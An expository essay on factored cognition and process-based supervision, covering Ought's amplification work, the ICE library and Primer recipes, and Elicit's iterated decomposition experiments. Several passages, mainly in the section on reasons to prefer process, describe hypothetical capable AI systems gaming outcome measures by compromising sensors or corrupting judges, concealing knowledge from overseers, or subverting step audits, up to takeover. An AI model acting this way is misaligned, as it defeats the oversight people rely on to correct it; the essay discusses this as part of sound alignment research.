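# Composed Language-Model Programs and Agent Scaffolding as Heirs of Factored Cognition

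## Factored cognition and the argument for supervising process

Factored cognition breaks a hard piece of thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks, each of which needs little knowledge of the rest. The name comes from Ought, a non-profit that looked for ways machine learning could help people deliberate. Ought explored the idea with human participants from about 2018, and later with language models.

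Factored cognition with a language model takes the form of a composed program, which is ordinary code that calls the model several times and passes outputs from one call to the next. One call might pick out the relevant paragraph of a paper, and another might answer a question from that paragraph. Such programs have become common. Agents, which are language models that choose their next action in a loop and use tools such as web search, have become common too. Some agents split up a job and hand the pieces to other agents.

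All of this resembles what Ought was building. Ought was building it because it believed developers should supervise the steps an AI system takes to reach an answer. It thought that training the whole system on how good its answers look would become dangerous as systems grew more capable. Developers can build similar systems without sharing this reasoning, or even knowing about it.

### Fast copies of one person

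Ought's *Factored Cognition* opens with a thought experiment about a person who has a computer and 15 minutes to answer a question. She can answer many questions by looking up facts, doing calculations and weighing a few considerations, but not one about a branch of physics she has never heard of, because she would run out of time before learning the basics. The thought experiment then lets her delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, who are as capable and motivated as she is. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but that time passes so quickly from her perspective that she sees the answers immediately. Ought calls the result a one-step amplification of the person.

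Each copy can then have 100 copies of its own. Two rounds put 10,000 helpers at the bottom of the tree, and three put a million. None of them needs to understand the whole task. Ought wanted to find out which tasks such a tree could and couldn't do.

Factored cognition was of practical interest to Ought as a source of training data. To apply machine learning to deliberation, Ought needed records of people deliberating, and the only concrete way it knew to get them was to have people take explicit actions in narrow contexts. A model could learn to imitate those small actions, and using the model repeatedly would scale them up.

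The scheme comes from the work of Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). He was on Ought's board when Ought (2018) presented the project in a series of talks. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano (2016) began with the problem that it is hard to say what a powerful AI system should do. Imitating people isn't enough, since the point is to improve on human abilities, and stating human goals precisely would be a massive project in itself. He suggested defining a procedure that turns a weak question-answerer into a better one, typically by using the weak one many times.

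Christiano's example was whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. If the weak system doesn't know, a person can still ask it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and conclude that sugar is about six times more soluble. He then sketched a "leader" that creates subagents and asks them questions, followed by a version in which every subagent can create subagents too.

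He also described a task that might defeat the whole approach. Helpers who don't know calculus, each working for a single day, have to write a very good textbook on general relativity. No helper could understand the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to exist somewhere in the collaboration, and the helpers would still have to produce correct sentences. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar doubt in an exchange on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He couldn't see how many small, not very bright agents could add up to a powerful understanding unless they were in effect running a general intelligence that they didn't themselves understand. Christiano's answer was more about safety than ability. He said that misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, so the aim is to build weak agents free of the bad pressures and then combine them without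 adding any.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned amplification into a training method. A human expert $H$ breaks a question into subquestions, several copies of a model $X$ answer them, and the expert combines the answers. They write $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for this team and train $X$ to predict its answers. As $X$ improves, so do the team's answers, which gives $X$ better training targets. The method uses no external score, because the goal is implicit in how the expert splits questions and combines answers.

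They tried the method on five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm standing in for the human. One problem was to apply a permutation $\sigma$ to an item up to 64 times. Beyond single applications of $\sigma$, the algorithm knew only how to halve the work,

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)),$$

with one extra application for odd powers. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model that trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the decomposing algorithm per task, where ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues were clear that this sheds no light on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

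Ought later planned to keep the decomposition in the running system, where people could inspect it. Iterated amplification, by contrast, uses decomposition only for training. The finished model answers directly, and its internal procedure will generally not mirror the steps that produced its training data.

### From process to outcome

In April 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought published *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, the fullest statement of the plan. They wrote that it contained "almost no new ideas" and credited Christiano and Jon Uesato, another machine-learning researcher, with most of what was new.

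The essay places systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. In a process-based system, people can understand how the system breaks down its task, and they supervise its reasoning steps directly. Developers optimize an outcome-based system end to end and supervise only the final results. The version Ought posted for discussion opens with these definitions.

A system can look as if it belongs at the process end when it doesn't. Stuhlmüller and Byun's example is MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level without human data or hard-coded rules. It has three neural networks. One turns an observation of the board into an internal state, another takes a state and a move and gives the next state, and a third takes a state and gives its value along with probabilities for the next move. Although the second network looks like a model of the world, training adjusts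 all three jointly to maximize expected reward and stay consistent with one another, so the "state" need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. The networks are functions that, when chained, are useful for choosing winning moves.

At the process end, people trust a result because of how someone arrived at it. Archaeologists can't check the age of the oldest stone tools against a known answer. They trust their estimate because they can infer the age of the surrounding sediment from iron-bearing minerals that preserve the state of the earth's magnetic field.

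Stuhlmüller and Byun use a more everyday example, reviewing scientific literature. Someone who wonders whether to take iron supplements might begin by clarifying what kind of iron she means and what benefit she hopes for. She then searches for candidate papers. For each one, she asks whether it addresses her question in people like her, whether it reports a randomized trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether the risk of bias is acceptable. She discards the papers that fail and synthesizes the rest. If none are left, she relaxes the question and searches again. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this "far from a great process", but it has the property they care about: each question makes sense by itself, so a person can demonstrate how to answer it or judge an answer to it.

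Building a process-based system therefore means breaking a long task into short ones that are independently meaningful, which is what factored cognition does. The designer can do this in advance or, for better scalability, the system can do it as it runs, since deciding how to split a task is another subtask. The essay thus already allowed for machines that write their own decompositions.

Stuhlmüller and Byun expected most real systems to fall between pure process supervision and pure outcome supervision. Their example was WebGPT, an OpenAI language model that answered questions by browsing the web in a text-only environment. A pure process version would train separate models to write search queries, extract relevant passages and summarize, each on human demonstrations or feedback. By their account, WebGPT kept the visible steps but learned whatever query strategies led to highly rated final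 answers.

That account is slightly oversimplified. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from Ought, reports that WebGPT worked best when it combined imitation of human demonstrations with rejection sampling, in which the system produces several answers and keeps the one that a model of human ratings scores highest. The best version therefore did copy human behaviour, and it used the outcome signal to choose among finished answers. WebGPT still belongs in the middle of the spectrum, but a system can use an outcome signal at more than one point, and a description of its visible steps won't show where.

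### Two reasons to prefer process

The first reason to supervise process is that some tasks have no usable outcomes to train on. Nobody can train a system on the results of thirty-year forecasts without waiting thirty years, and much of policy, institutional planning and AI alignment research has the same problem. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of designing a public transit system. One could learn from the long-term health of real transit systems, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. Outcomes are easy to collect for keeping people watching videos, persuading them in short conversations and designing toxic molecules. If AI improves fastest where feedback is fast, it will get good at persuasion well before it gets good at foresight. Ought called the remedy "differential capabilities", meaning progress on tasks with slow feedback relative to those with fast feedback.

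The second reason is that capable systems will game their outcome measures. A developer can't write down an objective like "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so she trains on a proxy, usually some judgement that things seem good. A weak system scores well on the proxy mostly by doing what she wants. For a stronger system, it may be easier to compromise the sensors or corrupt the institution that does the judging. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought that sufficiently strong optimization would eventually find ways to do this, which in the extreme case leads to AI takeover.

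Supervising process is supposed to help because there is no outcome measure to game. People choose or train each component based on an argument that it will do its local job well. The proposal describes this as "safety by construction", which is stronger than what it goes on to argue. Every neural network is outcome-based to some extent, since training adjusts its internal weights to improve the performance of the whole network. Decomposition can still limit how much hidden computation happens between two readable steps. A model with little room for hidden computation has less chance to build up extensive knowledge that it conceals from its overseers.

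In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), the alignment researcher Steve Byrnes wrote that his first reaction to process-based supervision was that it mixed a plan to have the system print out its steps and audit them with a hope that the printed steps are the only relevant thing going on. But a capable model could do a great deal of thinking before each printout, some of it about how to subvert the audit.

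Byrnes concluded that the phrase "process-based supervision" covers at least two different proposals. Ought's relies on limiting the black-box computation within each step. The version taken up by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, allows hours of unobserved thinking and relies instead on never basing training rewards on the real-world consequences of the system's actions. This second version is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". If each step involves only a little hidden processing, Byrnes no longer worries that the model will turn on its overseers, but he doubts that it can do much useful work.

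Ought's safety argument is strongest when the steps are small, but that is also when it is least clear that the steps add up to expert work, the same problem as in the relativity textbook example. The 2022 essay doesn't settle whether they do. Ought was betting that much of the work people care about would divide well enough, and its experiments with Elicit, its AI research assistant, were one way to test this.

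### Two attractors

Even if process-based systems are safer, people might not keep them process-based. Stuhlmüller and Byun treated both ends of the spectrum from process-based to outcome-based systems as attractors, states that a technology tends to stay in once it reaches them.

Optimizing for outcomes is attractive because adjusting all the parts of a system together can almost always raise its overall score. Suppose a team divides a system into meaningful parts, such as a query writer, a passage extractor and a summarizer, and tracks a single number for the whole system, such as how highly users rate the answers. If the team tunes all three parts to raise that number, the extractor learns to return whatever makes this particular summarizer produce well-rated answers, instead of learning to find relevant passages. Those passages could be vivid and one-sided, or could compensate for some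 quirk in the summarizer. The name "extractor" is then no longer a reliable guide to what the part does, and nobody can evaluate the part in isolation.

"Supervise Process, not Outcomes" illustrates the pull toward process with an imagined advanced system that polices itself. One component suggests actions and gives reasons for them, and another weighs their costs and benefits before they take effect. When the first suggests changing a few weights because this empirically improves results on some metric, the second rejects the change. It would break a rule that every component must have a clear role that makes sense independently of the global objective. The system's own evaluation process thus keeps it process-based.

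The authors conceded that this basin of attraction looks much narrower than the other. It protects only individual systems, and it assumes a fairly sharp distinction between components with a clear role and those without one.

In a comment on the essay, Ivan Vendrov questioned the rule itself. He agreed that an evaluator enforcing it would certainly work, but asked why the system's maintainers would install one, since in any concrete deployment they would face strong pressure to optimize end to end for the outcome metric. The reply was that a system tuned only on outcomes, without insight into how it achieves them, may misbehave when conditions differ from those in training, and that maintainers have reason to fear this even if they ignore catastrophic risks, which would mostly harm others.

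The reply gives a commercial reason to want some insight into process, but not a reason to avoid tuning the system against the metric. A maintainer who worries about unfamiliar conditions can tune end to end and then test on a wider range of cases, and she will probably do so if tuning gives her a better product. Vendrov's argument seems stronger on this point.

Vendrov suggested that process-based systems might win for a different reason, their lower cost. A robotic arm could run on one network that maps images straight to motor commands, or on a general-purpose vision network joined to a general-purpose action network. The second design is likely to be cheaper where training is the main expense, because many products can share the same two networks. Developers would then keep systems modular to save money, without a rule requiring it. Vendrov also questioned whether a complicated process-based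 system is any easier to make safe. He thought he could probably predict the failures of a network optimized for a known outcome in a known environment better than those of a program with thousands of hand-written lines. Perhaps limited human supervision should go into specifying outcomes more carefully.

In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun thought it was still undecided whether process-based or outcome-based systems would prevail. They considered process-based systems more common overall, because most software used little machine learning and used it for small, understandable steps. But the field had been moving toward outcome-based systems. Computer vision and language processing had both begun with structured systems and switched to end-to-end ones, which were much better. A year later, Reppert and colleagues were more pessimistic, expecting outcome-based training to "eventually crush" process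 supervision on performance unless someone built scalable infrastructure for process supervision. Ought's contributions to that infrastructure included the Interactive Composition Explorer, a tool for writing and debugging composed programs, and a tutorial called the Factored Cognition Primer.

The essay sets a modest standard for success. Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote that "we're likely in good shape" if most systems are largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome-based optimization, around the time AI becomes transformative.

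### What can come apart

Ought's plan uses a decomposition that people can read, supervises each step, and avoids end-to-end optimization, all for the sake of safety. These four features don't have to go together.

Several of these systems have some of these features and lack others. MuZero has parts with sensible names but no supervision of any of them. WebGPT took readable steps, but ratings of its final answers shaped the result. Iterated amplification was designed for safety and used no external reward, but the finished model has no decomposition to read. Ordinary software in 2022 consisted of understandable modules that nobody had arranged as a defence against misaligned AI. A reader who knows only that a system "breaks problems into steps" therefore knows little about how much of the plan it carries out.

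Reppert and colleagues noticed that researchers meant different things by "process", and they listed four dimensions of variation. Causality covers how the steps connect and whether the model uses them. Content covers what the steps do, such as bringing in more of a long paper, calling an outside tool or applying a second line of reasoning. The designer is whoever decides how the steps fit together. Purpose is what the decomposition is for, which might be better performance, closeness to an ideal way of reasoning, or easier supervision. They also divided "supervision" by its goal, by who does it, and by whether the supervisor knows the right answer.

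Content mostly describes a system and doesn't test it against Ought's plan. The other dimensions, together with the spectrum from process to outcome, yield five questions that one can put to any composed program or agent:

1. Who designs the decomposition? It may be a developer in advance, a user, or the model as it works. Mixtures are common, as when a developer supplies a menu of possible steps and the model picks from it.
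2. Is each step's output really used? A model may write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning in words before its answer, and the order of the text doesn't prove that the answer depended on the reasoning. If a separate call receives the written reasoning and has no other information from which to solve the task directly, the dependence holds by construction.
3. What signal tunes the parts? A developer can adjust a step because it does its own job badly, or because the change raises a score on final results. The second route leads toward the outcome attractor even when every step remains in plain language.
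4. Who reads the steps? A developer may read them to find bugs, a user to decide whether to trust an answer, another model to catch errors as they happen. It is also possible that the system records everything and nobody looks.
5. What reason do the builders give? Those who decompose a task for accuracy or lower cost have no particular motive to keep the decomposition once a single end-to-end model does better. Builders who do it for the sake of oversight have a reason to keep it even then, at some price in performance.

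## Ought's Interactive Composition Explorer and Factored Cognition Primer

In October 2022, six months after *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, Ought released the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a Python library, and the *Factored Cognition Primer*, a tutorial, hoping that other people would use them to build process-based systems. Ought said it aimed to advance process-based supervision for language models, and it was already using ICE in its work on Elicit. It also wanted collaborators, since it thought research on factored cognition "parallelizes unusually well". Different people could presumably write programs for different tasks without much coordination.

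Ought had built similar tools before ICE. Its published code includes Patchwork, a command-line program for recursive question-answering, and Mosaic, a web app for the same purpose. ICE was more general because developers could write any decomposition as ordinary Python.

### How ICE works

Ought uses "recipe" to mean a program that describes how to break down a task. According to ICE's documentation, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces under the title *Interactive Composition Explorer*, a good recipe is one that would produce a good overall answer if a person did each step well in isolation. A bad answer can therefore result from a recipe that splits the task badly or from a step done badly.

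The documentation calls whatever carries out a step an "agent", which is confusing now that the word has come to mean almost the opposite. An ICE agent does one small thing, such as completing a text or choosing between "yes" and "no". It keeps no memory between steps and gets no information about which recipe is calling it.

A developer can run the same recipe with different agents by switching its mode. In machine mode, the default, a language model (usually GPT-3 in 2022) carries out the steps. In human mode, ICE shows the developer each prompt at the command line, and she types an answer. In augmented mode, ICE also shows her the model's answer, which she can accept or replace. Human mode lets her test the recipe directly, because if she answers every step carefully and the result is still poor, a better model won't help.

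While a recipe runs, ICE records an execution trace. Developers write most of a recipe as asynchronous functions because calls to a language model are slow, and asynchronous functions let the program do other work while it waits for a result. By default, ICE records only calls to these functions, on the assumption that ordinary functions are simple and fast. For each recorded call, it saves the inputs, the output, the source code and any intermediate values that the developer has marked. Reppert and colleagues designed the trace format to handle runs with hundreds or thousands of model calls.

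The developer reads the trace in a web browser, in three panes. An expandable tree shows which function called which, in order. A table lists calls and their recorded values, so she can pick one function, such as the one that judges whether a paragraph is relevant, and compare every use of it. A detail pane shows everything about a single call. Most prompts are fixed templates with values filled in, and ICE colours those values in this pane. When the final answer is wrong, she can open the last call and quickly see whether an earlier step supplied a passage with the right information.

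An ICE trace records the exact prompt and response for each model call, but not what happens inside the network between them. Ought's hope of limiting this hidden computation therefore depended on how small developers made each step, and ICE does not require small steps.

### Recursive question-answering

The Primer, by Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022), builds up from a one-line program to recipes that combine several others. Its central example is amplification, with GPT-3 in place of the person and her copies. The recipe takes a question and a depth. At depth 0 the model just answers. At any greater depth, the program does three things:

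1. It prompts the model to write two to five subquestions that would help with the question. Each must stand alone, so that someone who hasn't seen the original question can answer it.
2. It runs the whole recipe on each subquestion, with the depth reduced by one.
3. It puts the subquestions and their answers into a new prompt as background information, and has the model answer the original question, using the background "where helpful".

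Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried this on the question "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?" The model proposed five subquestions: what creatine is, what cognition is, how creatine affects cognition, what its cognitive benefits are, and what its cognitive side effects are. At depth 0, the model answered that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other dementias. At depth 1, it answered that the effect is mixed, with some studies finding better memory and reaction time and others finding no effect. At depth 2, it gave much the same answer in different words.

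The example is weak evidence that amplification works, even though the longer answers sound more responsible. The recipe doesn't look anything up, so every "study" comes from the model's memory, and the tutorial doesn't check the answers against the literature. The third subquestion nearly repeats the original question, so much of the improvement at depth 1 could have come from asking GPT-3 the same thing twice in slightly different words.

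The branches in the example also can't correct each other, because each works alone, and Ought's plan was likely to run into this problem elsewhere. In one run, the branch on how creatine affects cognition described the evidence as mixed, while the branch on benefits returned an unqualified claim that creatine improves cognition in healthy adults. The last call has to reconcile the two without any information about where either came from. The recipe also doesn't guarantee that the last call uses the subanswers, since its prompt contains the original question and the model could answer it directly.

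Recursion is expensive. Let $C(d)$ be the number of model calls at depth $d$, and suppose that every question produces $b$ subquestions. A question at depth 0 takes one call. At greater depth, it takes one call to write the subquestions, one to give the final answer, and $b$ complete runs at the next depth down:

$$C(0) = 1, \qquad C(d) = 2 + b\,C(d-1).$$

With three subquestions each time, the program makes 5 calls at depth 1, 17 at depth 2 and 53 at depth 3. With five, as in the creatine example, it makes 7, 37 and 187. For $b$ subquestions and depth $d$, the number of calls grows roughly as $b^d$, and most of them are in the bottom layer.

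Waiting time grows much more slowly than the number of calls. Sibling subquestions don't depend on one another, so ICE can run them in parallel, and each extra level adds only two rounds of waiting. A run at depth 3 takes 7 rounds whether it makes 53 calls or 187. Ought wanted steps to be independent so that people could judge each one by itself, but that independence also makes the program fast.

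The recipe applies the same depth to every branch, however easy the question. At depth 2, the program breaks even "What is creatine?" into subquestions. Stuhlmüller and colleagues left three improvements as exercises for the reader. The first is to show the model the questions above a subquestion in the tree when it answers that subquestion. The second is to ask subquestions one after another, so that later ones can depend on earlier answers. The third is to let the model decide whether to answer or ask more subquestions. All three would probably give better answers, but the first two would give up some of the isolation that made the steps easy to check and quick to run.

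### Debate, verification and tools

In the debate recipe, two agents called Alice and Bob take opposite sides of a question. On each turn, the program shows one agent the debate so far, instructs it to win "using reason and evidence", and adds its reply to the transcript. After eight turns it prints the transcript. The recipe has no judge, although one of the exercises is to add one. In the sample debate on legalizing drugs, Alice claims that all drugs have been legal in Portugal since 2001. Portugal decriminalized possession for personal use but did not legalize drugs. An opponent is useful as a check only if it catches such errors, and Bob does not challenge this one.

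The verifier recipes are based on the idea that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. The simplest recipe prompts the model to judge whether an answer is correct and uses the probability it gives to "yes". Stuhlmüller and colleagues tested this on a school problem about cookies, whose answer is 6. The model gave a 7% probability that the answer was correct when shown only the answer, and 32% when also shown the worked solution. It then checked each of the solution's four steps separately, assuming the earlier steps were correct, and gave probabilities of 76%, 57%, 51% and 83%.

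All four steps were correct, and the model rated each one more likely right than wrong. But the product of the four probabilities is about 18%, lower than the 32% the model gave the solution as a whole. Longer arguments will generally score lower on this measure, even when they are sound. The Primer asks how anyone could become confident in an answer this way, but doesn't offer a solution. This is a problem for the whole plan, because many small checks can't justify trust in a long piece of reasoning if the checker is only slightly better than a coin toss on each step.

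Reading the steps did help when the model wrote them itself. In another chapter, one call generates reasoning about the cookie problem and a second call turns it into a short answer. The answer was 12, and the reasoning shows that the model treated "4x 2 dozen batches" as eight batches of 24 cookies, which doubled the total. A person can find that mistake in a few seconds by reading the reasoning, but not from the answer alone.

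The tool-use recipes give the model a web search or a Python interpreter. When asked to multiply 578,921 by 12,312, the model alone gave an answer about 1% too high. With the interpreter, the model writes the expression `578921 * 12312` in one call, ordinary code evaluates it, and the model reports the correct result in a final call. The interpreter made a larger difference on a question about the value of $500 after 16 years at 3.7% interest. The model's answer was more than a million dollars without the interpreter and $894.19 with it. Running whatever code a model writes is risky, and the chapter warns readers not to do it outside highly experimental programs.

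### Letting the model choose the next step

In all these recipes, the developer chooses the steps and their order. The model fills in the content, including the subquestions, but it can't start a web search halfway through a debate. The chapters on action selection begin to shift the choice of steps to the model.

The first of them gives the model three options: run a web search, run a computation, or write out some reasoning. Each option has a short description of when it is helpful and a recipe that carries it out. The program asks the model which option would help most with the question, reads off the probability of each, and runs the most probable one. For the population of Germany, the model gave web search 99%. It chose computation for the square root of $2^8$ and reasoning for whether transhumanism is desirable, both with similar probabilities. The choice was less clear-cut for "What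 are the effects of climate change?", where search got 77% and reasoning 22%.

The developer still controls a good deal here. She wrote every recipe the model can choose from and can test each one separately, and the model makes a single choice that anyone can read in the trace. But many questions need more than one action. Ought's *Iterative action selection*, the next chapter, gives the example of comparing the logarithms of the populations of the United States and China. A sensible approach is to look up the two populations, then compute. The program would have to show the model the results so far, let it choose another action, and repeat until the model was ready to answer.

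The chapter stops there, with the note "Alas, this chapter hasn't been written yet," and leaves the loop as an exercise. Ought did have a working version, since the page links to an example trace and a code file in the ICE repository, but it never wrote the explanation. In the last chapter, also an exercise, Stuhlmüller and colleagues propose adding the loop to amplification, so that the model could at any point search, compute, check its reasoning or ask a further subquestion. They call this "a fairly small tweak".

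People now call that loop an agent. ReAct, a method from the same year, also used such a loop, in which models alternated between written reasoning and actions such as searches. Replacing a fixed recipe with the loop takes a small change in code but greatly changes supervision, because a developer can no longer tell from the program which steps will occur. The program shows her only the actions available to the model, and she has to read the trace to find out what the model did with them.

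### What became of ICE

Ought did not maintain ICE for long. The *ought-ice* page on piwheels, an index of Python packages, lists version 0.3.0 in November 2022, 0.4.0 in December and 0.5.0 on 22 February 2023, and no later releases. In September Ought (2023) announced that it had spun off Elicit as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Elicit bought Ought's intellectual property, raised $9 million and took on most of the staff. Ought's board expected the non-profit's operations to be "minimal for the next few years".

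The software then fell out of date. Ecosyste.ms lists open reports that ICE fails with newer versions of Pydantic, a Python library it depends on, and that it can't read PDFs because it relies on an Elicit test server that users can no longer reach. Ought's GitHub page shows that 563 users have starred, or bookmarked, ICE, which suggests a modest following but doesn't show how many people ever ran a recipe.

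The developer of *langchain-visualizer* adapted ICE's viewer for LangChain, a much more widely used library for chaining model calls. In the demonstration, an agent must identify an actress's boyfriend and then raise his age to the power 0.23. Like the question about populations, this requires a search followed by a computation, so LangChain users could use Ought's viewer to watch the loop that Ought had left as an exercise. The developer preferred ICE's interface, especially its coloured prompts, but conceded that LangChain's own tracer was "definitely better supported".

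Tools like ICE's viewer are now standard. OpenAI's *Tracing* documentation describes a dashboard, on by default, that shows each step an agent took, including any work it delegated to other agents, with the step's inputs, outputs, duration and status. MLflow, a platform for machine-learning developers, shows a tree of steps with the inputs and outputs of each, much as ICE did. In LangChain's survey *State of Agent Engineering*, 89% of organizations had some way of observing their agents, and 62% could inspect individual steps and tool calls. LangChain sells such tools, and its respondents may well be more likely than other developers to use them, so the true figures could be lower.

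The makers of these tools mostly describe them as aids to debugging and running software. Langfuse, an open-source tracing platform, is presented as a way for developers to "monitor, debug and evaluate" their agents. Grafana Labs, a monitoring company, describes OpenAI's dashboard in almost the same terms. But ICE was a debugger too, and Ought advertised it as one. When Reppert and colleagues used it to supervise a process, the developer did the supervising and always had the correct answer for comparison. Ought expected the same habit of inspecting steps to matter later, on tasks where nobody has the correct answer. Developers who trace their agents to find out why a customer got a bad reply could use the same tools for that kind of oversight, but they have no particular plan to do so.

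Teams may also lack the time to read their traces. *LangChain Tackles AI Agent Observability Gap With New Insights Tool* (Ding, 2026) quotes Dev Shah as saying that teams with more than 100,000 traces a day do "literally nothing" with them. The article promotes a product that sorts traces automatically, so the remark is partly a sales pitch. But it is plausible, because one person spending a minute on each trace would need more than 200 eight-hour days to read one day's output.

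Some tools do have oversight as a stated purpose. In *Agent Trajectory Explorer*, Desmond, Lee and colleagues argue that an agent's raw records are a poor format for "human analysis and oversight". They built a viewer at IBM in which AI developers and researchers can also give feedback on what the agent did. omarmung's *icejs*, a small rewrite of ICE in another programming language, lists an "approval" mode in which the model answers and a person has to approve every call. That is close to what Ought meant by supervising each step, but few people would leave the mode on when one question at depth 3 takes 53 calls.

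## Iterated decomposition at Elicit

Ought tested its tools on its research assistant, Elicit, which finds papers and answers questions about them. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert and colleagues took three kinds of question that Elicit answered badly, used ICE to rewrite the program for each, and measured the improvement. The paper describes in detail how Ought supervised reasoning steps in practice. The developers relied on correct final answers more than one might expect given Ought's argument for supervising process.

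### The workflow

Iterated decomposition is a routine for improving a composed program by hand. It has five steps:

1. The developer writes a minimal program. To find out what placebo a trial used, the program might pick the most relevant section of the paper and then have a model name the placebo from that section.
2. She runs the program on test papers for which she already has correct answers, known as gold standards.
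3. She scores the program's answers against the gold standards.
4. Where an answer is wrong, she reads the execution trace to find the call that failed. Perhaps the program picked the wrong section, or perhaps it picked the right one and the model misread it.
5. She repairs that call by splitting it up, giving it more context, having the model reason before it answers, or rewording the prompt. Then she returns to step 2.

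She stops when the program is good enough or when she runs out of time or money.

Ought made its own gold standards for the two tasks about medical trials. Two workers on a data-labelling platform each wrote an answer, and a trusted person at Ought settled on the final version, usually after substantial changes. The team also corrected gold answers when it noticed errors during evaluation.

All three tasks started from the program Elicit was running at the time. A small model called monoT5 ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance to the question, and text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family, answered from the top paragraph alone.

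### Did the trial use a placebo?

People who review medical trials ask about placebos because a convincing one keeps participants from guessing which group they are in. The program had to determine whether each trial used a placebo and, if so, describe it. Reppert and colleagues chose this task partly because it was fairly easy and they expected to succeed. Elicit's existing program classified 71% of 48 trials correctly and correctly described the placebo in 25% of 20 trials.

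All 14 trials that it misclassified had used a placebo. Every error arose in the selection step, where monoT5 missed the part of the paper that mentioned the placebo most clearly. In a trial of vitamin C for sepsis, for instance, it picked a paragraph comparing outcomes in the vitamin C and placebo groups instead of the description of the placebo, dextrose in water.

The new program had two branches. One followed the developers' own reasoning about a trial's arms, the groups that receive different treatments. It found the paragraphs that listed the arms, described each arm, asked whether any looked like a placebo, and then asked whether participants could tell which arm they were in. The other branch went through every paragraph separately and asked the model whether the paper used a placebo, based on that paragraph alone. A fixed rule combined the answers. The branch returned "no" if any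 paragraph indicated that there was no placebo, and otherwise returned "yes" if at least one paragraph indicated that there was one.

Classification accuracy rose to 98% (47 of the 48 trials), but the traces showed that almost all of the improvement came from the paragraph branch. Whenever the arms branch found a likely placebo, it also classified the arms as possibly distinguishable to participants, so it returned "unclear".

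In the published example, this went wrong on a trial that compared the antibiotic azithromycin with a placebo. An earlier call had already described the placebo as coming in an identical bottle, but the model still answered that participants could tell which arm they were in. The mistake is plain to anyone who reads that step, but the step stayed in the final program. The paragraph branch was getting the answers right, so fixing the arms branch would have done little for the score.

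The developers also wrote a much cruder classifier, a keyword rule that answered "no placebo" if the paper contained words like "open-label", "placebo" if it contained words like "placebo", and "no placebo" if it contained neither. The rule was right on 45 of 48 trials (94%), only two fewer than a program that questioned a language model about every paragraph, so classification is poor evidence that decomposition helps.

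Describing the placebo was harder, and the keyword rule scored only 10%. The new program ranked paragraphs by comparing them in pairs, then wrote its description from several of the best, since papers often scatter the details. It was correct on 13 of 20 trials (65%), compared with 5 for Elicit's program. The developers also tried putting as much of the paper as would fit into one prompt, which scored 30%. With so few trials, the difference between this simple approach and the new program narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.06$).

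That comparison is also dated. The model could handle only 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) at once, including its answer, so much of a long paper didn't fit. Reppert and colleagues wrote that their decompositions helped mostly by making better use of long context. Current models can read a whole paper in one call, so this reason for splitting up the work is now much weaker.

### Who took part, and who dropped out

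The second task was to reconstruct what happened to the participants in a trial. For each paper, the program had to identify the experiments, the arms of each experiment, and how well participants in each arm adhered to the treatment. Adherence was the hard part because papers discuss it in many ways and often don't discuss it at all.

Elicit's program scored 53% on adherence, which is lower than it would have scored by always answering "not mentioned". Only 56 of the 135 arms in the test set had any adherence information in the text, so that answer would have been right about 59% of the time. The program answered "not mentioned" for 51 of those 56 arms.

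Reppert and colleagues traced all 51 of these errors to selection. When they supplied the right passages and left the answering step unchanged, accuracy rose to 77%. They first tried to fix selection by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task. This raised selection accuracy from 72% to 94%, but it needed labelled data, and they found the result less interpretable than some of their later approaches.

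Their next method needed no extra training. The program showed text-davinci-002 a paragraph and the question, then measured how likely the model was to reply "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If $x_1, \dots, x_t$ are the tokens of that sentence, the paragraph's score is

$$s = \exp\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right),$$

the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each token. A low score means that the model finds "not mentioned" an unlikely reply, so the paragraph probably contains the answer. The program passed every paragraph below a threshold to the answering step, in the order of the original paper. On adherence, the share of relevant paragraphs it found rose from 9% to 76%.

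The developers then had the program put several worked examples at the start of the prompt for the answering step. An expert had made these by marking the relevant passages in other papers and writing the answers she would give. Without the examples, the model answered only that both groups in a nursing-home trial had complied well. Adding them produced an answer that also gave the average daily intake, about 400 kilocalories, which is the kind of detail the expert included in her answers.

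To test whether any of the results carried over to another field, the team ran the same methods on 100 questions from QASPER. This public dataset contains questions that specialists in natural language processing asked about papers in their field. The team counted an answer as correct if it meant the same as the expert's answer.

| Program | Experiments (50) | Arms (50) | Adherence (135) | QASPER (100) |
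|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit's existing program | 40% | 55% | 53% | 38% |
| With the new selection step | 55% | 78% | 61% | 55% |
| With new selection and demonstrations | 70% | 86% | 70% | 69% |

Better selection raised the adherence score by 8 points, and demonstrations raised it by another 9. Nothing else that the developers added to the new selection step improved adherence. They tried a "pruning" step that reread the chosen paragraphs together and dropped the unneeded ones, and another step that rewrote paragraphs so that they made sense out of context. Both helped somewhat with naming experiments, but they lowered the adherence score to 54%.

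The best program missed adherence information 18 times, down from 51, but it reported adherence information that wasn't there 12 times, up from 6. This is a mixed result for users, because "not mentioned" can prompt them to look for themselves in a way that a specific but wrong answer doesn't.

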